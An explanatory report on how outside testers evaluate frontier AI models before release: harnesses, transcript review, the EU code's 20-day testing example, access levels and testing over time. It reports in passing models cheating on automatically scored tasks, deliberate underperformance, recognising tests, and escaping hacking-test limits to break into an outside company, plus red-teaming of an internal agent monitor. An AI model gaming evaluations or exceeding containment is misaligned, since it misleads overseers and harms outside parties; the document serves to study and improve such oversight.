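AISI's Inspect is the best-known shared harness. Suppose a tester wants to use it to check whether a model can break into a small web server and read a hidden string.

The tester first defines the task, which has three main parts. The dataset contains the instructions and the correct string. The solver gives the model the instructions and tools and lets it work step by step. The scorer checks the answer. AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations* recommends selecting the model only when the solver or scorer runs, so that the task isn't tied to one model. The tester can then debug the task on a public model for weeks and, ideally, change only the model's name when access opens. AISI also tells testers to make sure that the prompt, tools and scorer are consistent. If the scorer accepts only the bare string but the instructions don't mention this, a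 model that puts the right string in a full sentence could score zero.

When the run starts, Inspect sets up an isolated environment, typically a container, which is a sealed-off part of a computer that behaves much like a separate machine. The container holds the hacking tools, and the target server runs in the same isolated environment. The model stays on the developer's machines, and Inspect sends it the instructions through the API. The model replies with a command, such as one that scans the server for weaknesses. Inspect runs the command in the container and sends back the output. This repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches its token limit.

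Inspect saves the whole exchange in a log. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which the international network of AI institutes published in July 2026, recommends storing the model version, the settings and the exact version of the test code with each log, and labelling trial runs so nobody confuses them with final ones. These records are especially useful if the developer replaces the checkpoint halfway through, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

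Finally, the scorer compares the model's answer with the correct string. For a longer answer, such as a laboratory protocol, a second model can do the grading. If the tester later finds a mistake in the scorer, they can often correct the scores from the logged answers, even after access to the model has ended. But some scorers have to inspect the server after the attack. If its container no longer exists, the tester has to run the task again, which requires access to the model.

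### What shared tools save

Apollo's experience is the closest thing to a published figure for the time Inspect saves. According to AISI, Apollo dropped its own framework after a three-month trial because Inspect had "features which would take us months to build ourselves", including secure environments for agents. Apollo now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, offers more than 200 ready-made tests, though most are public benchmarks rather than specialised tests for weapons knowledge.

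METR built its own harness, Vivaria, in 2023 and moved to Inspect in the January 2026 revision. It also built Hawk, a platform on top of Inspect, to run very large numbers of tests on rented computers. It has since released Hawk for others to use, including at least one government unit, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

In June 2026 AISI published its Engineering Playbook, which covers the infrastructure around a harness. The Playbook has five parts:

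- Evaluate covers the tests themselves.
- Isolate covers the sealed environments they run in.
- Connect covers the software between researchers and the companies whose models they call, which keeps records and controls costs.
- Run covers the researcher's working machine, data and computing.
- Scale covers hosting the largest open-weight models on the tester's own machines.

AISI spent two years building all this. It hasn't said how much of that time another team would save, and a new team would still have to adapt the code and learn to use it.

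Most of these time savings come before the access window opens. A new organisation might be ready to test months sooner, but a team that already has a working harness saves much less time.

The Codex setup guide that OpenAI gave METR for GPT-5.6 Sol can save time during the window itself. METR lists the guide among the things it received but doesn't describe its contents or estimate the time it saved. Such a guide could well be useful, given how badly GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did when METR tried it in Codex. Without instructions, a tester can't easily tell whether the model or the setup caused a poor result.

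Changing to a shared harness can also change the results. METR ran the same tasks on five models in both Vivaria and Inspect:

| Model | Time horizon in Vivaria | Time horizon in Inspect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes | +5% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes | +34% |
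| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes | −7% |

GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher when they ran the tasks in Vivaria. METR thinks its old scaffold suited them slightly better. The other differences could be due to chance, even the 34% rise for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On METR's larger suite, the two harnesses gave very similar results for the three models it tried. Changing the harness therefore seems a fairly small source of error for METR, though a tester with fewer tasks might not be able to tell its effect from a real change in the model.

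A shared harness also makes testers less independent of each other. If AISI, METR and Apollo all use Inspect, the same bug could distort all their results, and agreement among them would be weaker evidence than it looks.

### Choosing what to run

No tester can run 200 tests properly in two weeks. The network listed what to prioritise as an unsolved question in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. A 2026 paper on this question by the French institute INESIA recommends that testers first establish what decision their work will inform, who will make it, and which results would change the next step. They should then start with light tests, go deeper where those find something, and state the limitations in their report, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

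Suppose a developer has already decided to apply its strongest hacking protections to a new model but is unsure whether the model needs extra protections for biology. Another hacking test probably won't change what the developer does, so a tester with five days should spend most of them on biology.

INESIA's second recommendation, to start with light tests, is riskier. It works well if a light test gives some sign of a capability that a deeper test would find. But hacking tests with a low token limit can miss most of what the best models can do, so a tester who used one as a first check might see nothing alarming and move on. It would be safer to give a few of the hardest tasks the full token budget from the first day, since they can run overnight, and use light tests for the rest. The network says it is still an open question whether scaled-down versions of tests are good practice.

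Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, weigh what a test can reveal against the burden it creates. The burden includes the costs of developing and running the test, and any interference with the developer's work, such as access to sensitive parts of the model. If two tests are equally informative, only the less burdensome one is necessary. But they acknowledge that no single measure captures how informative a test is, so comparing tests requires judgement. A tester with a ready-made suite has already paid to develop it, so the suite will look less expensive than a new test, even if the new test would be more useful for the decision.

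Testers also have to decide how many tasks to use for tuning and how many to keep for the final score. The network suggests exploring by hand with two to five tasks, then, as a rule of thumb, tuning prompts and settings on 70–80% of the tasks and reporting results on the rest. It says a very large collection needs a smaller share for tuning. Keeping the final tasks separate avoids inflated scores but makes the result less precise. If a tester kept about 18 of AISI's 71 hacking exercises (a quarter) for the final score, a success rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 23 percentage points, compared with about 12 if all 71 were used.

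The network wrote its advice for automated tests in general and left problems specific to agents to other guides, so the advice is less useful for the tests that matter most here, such as long hacking tasks. The network plans further guidance, particularly on agents.

### Where automation breaks down

A new model may need a different scaffold from the last one, and testers have trouble choosing one in advance because they have to see how the new model behaves. METR chooses between several scaffolds, including Claude Code and Codex, during its practice runs.

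The model may also be running badly on the provider's machines. A wrong setting or a compressed version of the model can lower its scores without causing obvious errors. The network suggests trying a few tasks first and comparing the results with the developer's reported scores. A tester who finds a big difference should investigate before using up the rest of the window.

Prepared tasks can also become too easy, and this now happens within months. METR more than doubled its number of long tasks in January 2026, but 14 weeks later it warned that it could no longer reliably measure models as strong as Claude Mythos Preview. In November, Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's results again, adding tasks that should take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If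 models keep improving at the recent pace, those tasks may soon become too easy as well.

So far, testers can't rely on AI to design new evaluations. METR asked models to design some, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America.

Testers can partly solve this problem by using long tasks that need little manual scoring. In MirrorCode, which METR developed with the research group Epoch AI, an agent has to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. A tester can give both programs the same inputs and check whether the outputs match. METR says current agents can complete some of these tasks that would take people weeks. But this approach only works when software can check the answer, so it wouldn't help test whether a model can choose a promising research project.

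Automatic scoring also rewards models that find loopholes, as METR's widely varying estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. The network recommends turning off internet access where a task doesn't need it and checking that the test environment contains no solution files. Testers can do both before the window opens, but they still have to examine what the model did, because they can't anticipate every loophole a more capable model will find.

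### Can AI read the transcripts?

Testers can use AI for much of the first reading of test runs. METR uses language models and keyword searches, alongside manual checks, to flag runs that may involve cheating. Its AI review of GPT-5's reasoning caught many such cases.

Neither METR's *Progress Report* (2025) nor the network's guidance gives an error rate for that review. Nobody seems to have published one for the transcript reviews in any of the pre-release tests described so far. Without one, readers can't tell how many cheats the software missed.

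Suppose testers have two weeks to evaluate a model, and it cheats in 50 of 1,000 runs. An AI reviewer that flags 90% of the cheats and 4% of the honest runs would flag 83 runs (45 cheats and 38 honest runs) and miss five cheats. At ten minutes per transcript, people could check the flagged runs in about 14 hours, whereas checking all 1,000 would take about 167.

But a real tester doesn't know that the reviewer catches 90% of cheats. The network recommends checking such software against human judgements on a representative sample. Suppose people read 60 of the 917 unflagged transcripts at random and find no cheating. They can be about 95% confident that fewer than 45 cheats remain in the rest, but that doesn't help much if there are only 50 cheats in total. To be equally confident that fewer than five remain, they would have to read more than 400 transcripts, which would take about 70 hours.

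Testers can do much of this checking beforehand by measuring the AI reviewer's accuracy on transcripts from public models. That accuracy may not fully carry over to the new model, which could cheat in ways that are new to the reviewer. Checking a smaller sample from the new model would at least show whether the error rate had changed a lot.

Testers can also concentrate on the runs that affect the conclusion most. A missed cheat on a long task can raise the time horizon far more than one on a five-minute task. METR's January suite had 31 long tasks, so a model that attempts each six times makes 186 runs. If it passes a third, there are 62 successes to check. Two people could read those transcripts within a day at ten minutes per transcript, although transcripts of long tasks may well take longer.

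The network's members agree that testers should check their results, for example by analysing transcripts, even when resources are limited. A tester with three days could therefore be better off running half as many tasks and checking the results carefully.

### Comparable scores and the questions they leave out

Ready-made benchmark suites can make a short window look sufficient when it isn't. A tester with a good harness can run dozens of benchmarks in a few days and publish a long table of scores. Readers may assume from the long table that the testing was thorough, even if none of the tests addresses the main danger.

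The network warns that automatic scoring can also push testers towards measuring abilities that software can grade easily and away from the ones they care about. The two differed in METR's November results. Newsroom America reports that models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding, and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A suite of only checkable tasks would have made models look closer to doing research on their own than they are, and in other areas such a suite could miss a danger altogether.

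Public test questions can also end up in a model's training data, which may raise its score without any real gain in ability. Private tasks reduce this risk, but outsiders can't inspect them for faults.

Without standard tests, testers would find it very hard to tell whether a new model is more dangerous than the last. AISI could report that Claude Opus 4.6 refused to help with safety research much less often than Opus 4.5 because it had run similar tests on both. If it had designed a new test for each model, the drop in refusals might only have reflected a difference between the tests.

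Testers can get this benefit without keeping everything the same. The network distinguishes between how a model produces its answers and how testers score them. It says scoring should be the same for every model, but testers who want to know the most a model can do may adapt the prompt to each one. Testers can therefore keep a good suite's tasks and scoring rules while changing the scaffold.

For tracking progress, the gain in comparability seems to far outweigh the drawbacks. A standard suite may also be enough for a release decision when a model is far below the threshold. It is a poor substitute for new experiments when a model is close to the threshold or may have a kind of ability that no existing test covers. Testers can sometimes do both, because a suite that works properly can run overnight, mostly unattended. They can then spend their days probing the model by hand, as long as they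 keep enough time to read the transcripts.

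## What minimum resources have been proposed?

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the most detailed list of what testers should get. Appendix 3 of the code's Safety and Security chapter, published on 10 July 2025, describes how companies that sign the code should have their models tested (European Commission, 2025). Independent testers, researchers and developers have since made their own proposals.

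The idea of a minimum testing period predates the code. The American telecommunications agency NTIA quoted an earlier suggestion by the AI researcher Toby Shevlane that industry standards or regulation "could require a minimum duration for pre-deployment evaluation", including the time that outsiders have access. The quoted passage doesn't specify a length.

### Appendix 3 of the EU code

Under the code, a testing team should have time to design or adapt its tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. The code gives at least 20 business days as an example, which it calls "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". Systemic risks include help with weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control and large-scale manipulation. The 20 days are a default, so a developer can argue for fewer if a test is quick, and a tester can argue for more if a method is new.

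The 20-day figure covers every stage of the work, so the tests themselves may run on far fewer days. The appendix also doesn't explicitly require that the tester have the model throughout, so a developer could try to count a week the tester spent writing tasks without access to it. Charnock and colleagues treat the figure as a length of access, which seems the better reading because testers need the model to debug and run their tests.

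The code gives no numbers for the other resources. Computing budgets should be adequate for long runs, many runs at once and repeat runs. Staffing should also be adequate, though a developer may accept an outside tester's own statement about the tester's staff. Engineering support should be enough to inspect results and fix software bugs or refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. METR could have used more engineering support when testing o1-preview, since many of the model's failures looked fixable.

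Where appropriate, testers should also see the model's chain of thought and internal workings, and have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers promise not to store or analyse testers' prompts or the model's answers without express permission. That would help with the problem METR had when testing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, when it avoided sending its private tasks over a connection that retained data.

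### Matching the people who might misuse a model

Companies that sign the code also promise that their tests will draw out at least as much of a model's ability as likely misusers could, so they must work out who those misusers are for each danger. A good scaffold and a few days may be enough to match a lone criminal with $1,000, but matching an organised group may take fine-tuning, specialised tools and many more tokens. The tests must also reflect how the developer expects people to use the model, so a model that will run inside a coding tool needs testing with comparable tools.

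Meeting this duty can take much more than 20 days. The code's rules on protecting models from theft describe one kind of attacker as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. Ten people working for three months put in about 600 days of work, while five outside testers put in 100 days over 20 business days. The comparison is rough, because thieves would spend most of their time breaking in rather than prompting a model, and testers may start with a version that doesn't refuse requests. Still, a test lasting 20 business days could easily fall well short of what such a group could do.

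### When a developer can skip outside testing

A developer doesn't need outside testers if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have gone through the full risk assessment or have been on the market before the code came out. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on lightweight benchmarks, apart from small gains that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause harm, or know of any other reason to think it is riskier.

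This lets a developer release a small, cheap version of its flagship without a month of outside tests, which seems sensible. It is riskier when a new model appears to match the last one, because light benchmarks can miss a real difference. For example, a difference between Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5 appeared only in longer hacking tests. The code calls for a wide safety margin for measurement errors but doesn't specify how wide.

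The other exemption applies when a developer can't find a qualified tester despite looking early, for example through a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exemption could apply often, since few organisations can do the work and those that can sometimes lack the capacity, as METR did for GPT-5.5. The appendix doesn't cover cases where a qualified tester turns the work down because the window is too short.

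Signing the code is voluntary, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that don't sign have to show by other means that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Soon after publication, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the chapter might shape expectations worldwide as a minimum standard of practice. METR (2025) has published a template safety framework based on the code, which includes a section on adequate resources for evaluations.

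### AEF-1, the testers' own standard

Several independent testers have formed the AI Evaluator Forum, and its first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for outside tests. The founding members include METR, SecureBio, RAND and the nonprofit lab Transluce, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). The European AI Office has endorsed AEF-1's key provisions, and this may influence what the office accepts as "adequate" under the code.

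*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the conditions for independent evaluation. Testers need at least open-ended queries and ideally access to the model's internals, enough computing for iterative and exploratory testing, and "sufficient time for thorough assessment". They should also control the test's scope and methods and how they present the results. Control over presentation is hard to reconcile with METR's agreements with OpenAI, which allowed the company to block conclusions that depended on non-public information.

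AEF-1 sets a more concrete standard for fine-tuning access than "sufficient". Charnock and colleagues report that the Forum recommends giving testers this access whenever a model's users can fine-tune it. Nobody then has to argue about whether a test needs fine-tuning, because the rule depends only on what the developer already offers users.

A tester with enough computing and access for one test may not have them for the next model. Adan and colleagues examined who controlled the computing, funding and model access in 12 African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government institutes. Groups that designed their own tests but depended on others for these resources were at most partly independent. In the joint exercises, the institutes that led the work also ran the models, while Kenya's institute wrote tasks and has no documented role in running the models. The same concern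 applies to a well-funded tester that uses free tokens the developer can withdraw after any test.

### Levels of access and assurance

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access to make the code's vague wording more concrete. Each level sets how deeply testers can access the model, how much information they receive, and how much time they have.

At the first level, testers get at least 20 business days, basic information about the model, and black-box access, including a helpful-only version, the chain of thought and the ability to switch off safety filters. Charnock and colleagues think this could suit minor updates or low-risk models. The second level adds fine-tuning, word probabilities and more detail about the developer's own tests, and could suit a model that is significantly more capable than earlier ones. The third level gives testers full access to the model's internals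 and more than 20 business days, and might suit a release that depends on their findings.

Charnock and colleagues argue that developers could offer the second level now. They think the third goes beyond current practice, because they know of no outside tester who has had full access to the internals of a closed model.

Deeper access can reduce the number of queries testers need, but they usually need extra time to use it properly, and detailed documents are little use to testers who have no time to read them. It is therefore odd that the minimum is the same at the first two levels, although testers at the second have much more to do.

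The link with the code is also weaker than Charnock and colleagues suggest. They sometimes describe 20 business days as a requirement, but the code gives it as an example. They match the first level to "best practice", which the code defines as what developers already accept as the best way to assess risk, yet they note that many testing windows are much shorter than 20 days.

A separate scheme, proposed in January 2026, covers audits of developers' safety practices and models. Its four AI Assurance Levels range from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checking designed to withstand deception. On this view, a short test can be worth doing as long as nobody presents it as the highest level of assurance.

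### Reporting standards and industry guidance

Some proposals would make developers and testers disclose what resources they had, without setting a minimum. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for biology and chemistry tests, covers how long a developer's own safety teams had to consider the results before release. A developer meets the minimum reporting requirement with any statement about this, and gets full credit for a rough number, such as a range of dates or the equivalent in full-time work.

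A tester could have a model for 20 business days and report on the last afternoon, leaving the developer no time to act on the findings. *STREAM (ChemBio)* treats having only a few hours or days to respond as a sign of a hurried approach.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes how its members arrange outside tests "where appropriate". It favours fitting the timing and depth of a test to the model, the context, the assessor and the risk. This is reasonable, but it lets the developer decide what fits, and a tester who thinks the time is too short has no figure to cite.

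OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) is mostly advice to testers. It recommends that those who want to show how much a model can do use the strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget a capable user would have. They should report the tokens, attempts, elapsed time and cost, and call the score a lower bound if a bigger budget was still raising it when they stopped. In OpenAI's example, an AISI hacking test, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million.

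OpenAI also wants testers to check every result for cheating, refusals, leaked answers, broken tasks and deliberate underperformance. METR's estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after people reviewed the runs and stopped counting successes that came from cheating.

All this takes time, but the playbook sets no minimum. OpenAI says it shares advice on elicitation and provides the model's reasoning where a test needs it, but it does not commit to a number of days, a query quota or the size of a tester's budget. A tester with one week would have to skip some of OpenAI's recommendations. The playbook also leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment, which Apollo felt unable to give a verdict on for Claude Opus 4.6.

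The table compares the proposals. A dash marks a subject outside the provisions described above.

| Proposal | Days | Computing | Engineering | Access | Disclosure | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | at least 20 business days, as an example | "adequate", for long, parallel and repeated runs | "adequate", with help to fix bugs and refusals | fewest safeguards, and internals where appropriate | details to the AI Office on request, summary to the public if necessary | on companies that sign |
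| AEF-1 | "sufficient" | "adequate", for iterative testing | — | open-ended queries at least | tester controls presentation | no |
| Charnock and colleagues | at least 20 business days, more at the top level | — | — | black-box, grey-box or white-box | developer informs tester, in more detail at higher levels | no |
| *STREAM (ChemBio)* | — | — | — | — | time the developer had to consider results | no |
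| Frontier Model Forum | fitted to the case | — | — | fitted to the case | — | no |
| OpenAI | no minimum | no minimum, but report the budget | elicitation advice, baseline run in Codex | reasoning where needed | budget, methods and checks | no |

The public may never learn whether a developer followed the code's 20-day example. Developers keep detailed evaluation records for the AI Office, but their published summaries need only describe the results at a high level.

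### Why 20 days?

Appendix 3 gives no evidence for the code's figure of 20 business days, and no published experiment seems to show that 20 is better than 10 or 40. Experienced testers' estimates provide most of the support for it. METR's target of a month for thorough elicitation and AISI's several weeks for its deepest tests are close to 20 business days, but both date from 2024, when tasks were much shorter.

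Counting days as well as people also matters in practice, because long runs often limit testers to one round of corrections per day. Eight people working for five days put in as much effort as two people working for 20 days, but they get a quarter as many chances to see what went wrong and try again.

Most published access periods are much shorter than 20 business days. METR had 10 business days with Claude Opus 5.5, and SecureBio had six weekdays with GPT-5.5. METR had access to GPT-5 for about 20 business days, though it reportedly didn't test throughout. Charnock and colleagues thought no developer had given outside testers more than 20. xAI reported in a survey that it gave more than five weeks for Grok 4, which would be an exception if accurate.

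These short windows don't prove that anyone broke the code, because the 20-day figure is an example, some models may be exempt, and another tester may have had longer. But if 20 days is right for most tests, most of the published tests were too short.

Even 20 days can be too few if the query quota is low. At 500,000 tokens per minute, AISI's hacking exercises alone could take nearly all of a four-week window. A developer could therefore allow the 20 days given in the code's example and still make thorough testing impossible, so the code needs a specific number for computing more than it needs one for time.

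### Objections to a fixed minimum

Developers' most obvious complaint is that longer testing would delay releases. A company that now gives outsiders 10 business days would have to find two more weeks, which is a real drawback when flagship models come out every few months. But companies could often start the testing earlier instead of releasing the model later. Anthropic had a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 for METR to test nearly seven weeks before the launch, and OpenAI's staff were using GPT-5.5 widely before outsiders had finished testing it.

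The earlier testing starts, the more likely the developer is to change the model afterward, leaving results that describe an outdated version. A developer could reduce this problem by keeping one checkpoint fixed for most of the window and giving testers the final version for the last few days. Testers would use the early weeks to get their tools working and find the model's weaknesses, then repeat the most important tests on the final version. Appendix 3 doesn't specify whether the 20 days start again when the developer replaces a checkpoint. If they did, developers would have a reason to avoid late changes, including ones that make the model safer.

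Longer tests also take up developers' staff time. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to deal with the testers and using a common standard to shorten negotiations. That would help with the paperwork, but testers would still need technical staff to repair faulty connections or explain why a model keeps misusing a tool. But much of this technical support comes at the start, so doubling the testing period probably wouldn't double the work.

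The security objection has become stronger in 2026. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two outside partners had found incidents in which models went beyond the intended limits of a hacking test. AISI had a similar problem in its July hacking test. Testers who used a longer window to run twice as many tests under the same conditions could expect about twice as many incidents.

Charnock and colleagues reply that developers can keep the model on their own servers, give testers accounts that expire automatically, and limit each person to the access they need. These measures protect a developer's secrets, but they wouldn't stop an agent from attacking an outside system. Preventing such an attack takes better containment, which a three-day test needs as much as a 20-day one. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends a written agreement on access rights, partly so that developers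 can specify the safeguards they want. It acknowledges that nobody can foresee every kind of access a tester will need.

The hardest objection to answer is that no single minimum suits every test. AISI ran a useful sabotage test in three working days because it had already built the tasks. A new trial of whether a model helps beginners in a laboratory might need more than 20. Some questions also depend more on access than on time. Apollo Research (2026) argues that models' ability to recognise tests undermines assessments like those in the code, and another week of ordinary queries would do little to solve that problem.

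The code partly answers this by giving 20 days only as an example, but that also makes the figure easy to ignore. A firmer version would keep 20 days as the default and require any developer that gives less to explain why in its system card. AISI's three-day test would easily have met this requirement, since AISI could have said its tools were ready and it needed no more time. A developer that was simply in a hurry would have to say so or invent a reason that the tester could contradict. Even then, developers might treat the minimum as the standard length and never offer more.

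### Counting effort instead of days

A minimum could instead specify the amount of work, such as 100 person-days of expert time or 50 million tokens per attempt. This would address the problem of long testing windows that testers lack the staff or quota to use. *STREAM (ChemBio)* already lets developers use full-time equivalents to report how long they considered their results.

Effort is harder to verify than dates. A tester could count junior staff as experts, and two person-days of skilled work may be worth more than 20 of unskilled work. Token minimums also go out of date quickly. A rule written in early 2025 might well have required 2 million tokens per attempt, a small fraction of what AISI allowed about a year later.

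Basing the testing budget on the attacker's budget would avoid some of this. A tester worried about a criminal with $10,000 could spend at least that much on the model's attempts at the relevant tasks. As tokens got cheaper, the same money would buy more testing. OpenAI recommends something close to this when it asks for the expected cost of each success.

A budget like this works best for threats such as hacking, where extra spending directly raises the chance of success. Attackers developing biological weapons may be limited mainly by laboratory skill and equipment, which a tester can't reproduce by buying more tokens.

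### Stopping when more effort brings no gain

Testers could also continue until further elicitation stops raising the score. OpenAI's advice on lower bounds suggests this approach, although OpenAI doesn't propose it as a rule for how much access testers should get. METR's 2024 guidelines apply a similar idea to engineering work, where the tester continues until no easily fixed failures remain. The appeal of this approach is that the length of the test depends on the model's results, so a model that keeps improving is tested for longer than one that reaches its limit in three days.

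For hacking, such a test might take a very long time. At the rate in AISI's illustration, doubling the token limit three more times, from 50 million to 400 million, would raise the score by another 16 points. At that limit, five attempts at each of the 71 exercises could use up to 142 billion tokens. This would take about 49 days at 2 million tokens per minute, and the score might still be rising.

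Testers would also have trouble telling when the gains had stopped. The margin of error on those exercises is at least 5 points, so testers could easily miss a gain of that size if they compared two separate sets of runs. They can do better by comparing different budgets within the same runs, as McFadyen and colleagues did.

A score may level off only because the tester has run out of ideas. Claude Opus 5, for example, did far better at the ARC-AGI-3 games once people had helped design its scaffold. A less skilled team would reach "no further gain" sooner and could honestly report that it had finished. The rule therefore needs a check on the quality of the attempt, such as a minimum number of different scaffolds or a review by another tester.

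Testers could often stop much earlier, because only models close to a threshold need the long test. Even the long test would probably need a limit in days, because developers can't plan a launch around a test with no end date. If the score was still rising when the tester reached that limit, the developer would have to decide whether to release the model knowing that it could do more than the test had measured.

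## Could testing be spread over time instead of fitted in just before release?

Testing could start months before a launch and continue after it. METR has argued since January 2025 that developers rely too heavily on the last weeks before release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares the usual approach to crash tests for cars and clinical trials of medical devices, where the main danger is to the customer. But a powerful AI model can do harm before it has any customers. Someone could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or the model could pursue goals nobody intended while the company uses it internally, or even during training.

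Developers use models long before outsiders finish testing them, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5. Testing can itself cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Earlier tests would not have prevented the break-in without better containment.

Commercial pressure is probably also highest just before launch, when any serious finding threatens a date the company has already planned around. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). A developer that hears about a problem four months before launch can change its training plans,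 but OpenAI had five days between METR's first report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and the publication of METR's results.

METR recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, at the latest. It also wants them to forecast a model's capabilities before training it, and to avoid building models that their protections can't handle.

### Other times to test

| When | Who does the work | Access | What it can't catch |
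|---|---|---|---|
| During training | the developer, sometimes with outsiders | partly trained checkpoints | abilities that later training adds |
| All year round | a few trusted outsiders | internal models, staff and documents | whatever the company keeps out of scope |
| During a limited release | outside testers and selected customers | the finished model | misuse that selected customers would never try |
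| After general release | anyone who can pay | usually what customers get | harm that has already happened |
| After the developer's risk report | outside reviewers | the report, sometimes with internal data | evidence the developer left out |

Tests during training give the earliest warning. Suppose a model solves 10%, 20% and 30% of a set of hacking tasks at three monthly checkpoints, and the developer's threshold is 40%. If the trend continues, the developer has about a month to prepare its protections. But the model could improve suddenly in the last month, particularly if the developer trains it to use tools then. Somebody therefore still has to test the finished version.

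Repeating a full test at every checkpoint also uses a lot of tokens. AISI's 71 hacking exercises can use up to 17.8 billion tokens, so running them at five checkpoints could use 89 billion, which would take about a month of continuous running at 2 million tokens per minute. A tester with a limited quota would do better to run a small fixed set of hard tasks at each checkpoint and save the full test for the end.

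In a limited release, the developer gives the finished model to selected organisations first, and testers can keep working until the public release. AISI's second round of tests on Claude Mythos Preview, for example, used a checkpoint that Anthropic had also given to its partners. Anthropic has since paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures can keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. If it gives new models to selected customers during the pause, testers could have much longer than two weeks to test them. The customers' experience would reveal less about misuse, because a developer chooses customers it trusts.

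Retesting after release has no deadline, and testers can use better scaffolds and cheaper tokens. METR retested GPT-5 six months after its release and found little that it had missed earlier. But the public version of a model refuses dangerous requests and often has filters around it, so someone retesting for weapons knowledge would learn much more if the developer kept the helpful-only version available to testers after launch.

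### Testers who stay, and reviewers who read

Some developers have begun to give trusted testers standing access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". It was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with others. Anthropic explained that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, but it can show the evidence to outsiders who then publish their conclusions.

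Standing access also lets testers examine things that querying a model would not reveal. In autumn 2026, two employees, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR. Earlier that year, a METR employee had spent three weeks on similar work at Anthropic.

The developer still decides what such a tester may examine, which was the subject of the dispute between Apollo and OpenAI. A tester with permanent access to unreleased models is also a more attractive target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. There are also few such testers, and Axios reports that fast progress and sharply rising computing costs are already straining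 them, though METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August.

Outsiders need less access to review a developer's risk report, in which the developer argues that the danger from its models is acceptable. They check whether the evidence supports that argument. METR has published five such reviews of Anthropic's reports since October 2025. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that one section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem, which another month of testing the model would not have exposed, was that Anthropic cited a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and question framing.

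These reviews tend to come late. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and dated its sabotage risk report 11 February. METR (2026), which saw an unredacted version of the report, published its review on 12 March, five weeks after the release.

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 report, with very different access. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the report, and they called the result relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted that review but did neither. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also had extensive internal data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed an early warning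 threshold by then. That disagreement became public on 5 November, 16 weeks after 15 July, though METR may have raised it privately sooner. Between those dates, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5.

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about auditing before the science is ready to support it. Companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could clearly verify or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. If she is right, giving a reviewer more months would help less than publishing the evidence so that more people can argue about what it means.

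### METR's company-wide assessments

METR has tried to spread testing over time more systematically by assessing whole companies at regular intervals, regardless of what they are releasing. The first assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR examined whether AI agents used inside these companies could start running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission.

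According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought. METR's limited time with Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 was probably part of this access. The companies also provided non-public information about what their models could do, how they used and monitored AI internally, and how fast they were progressing. METR also ran its own tests, including eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure.

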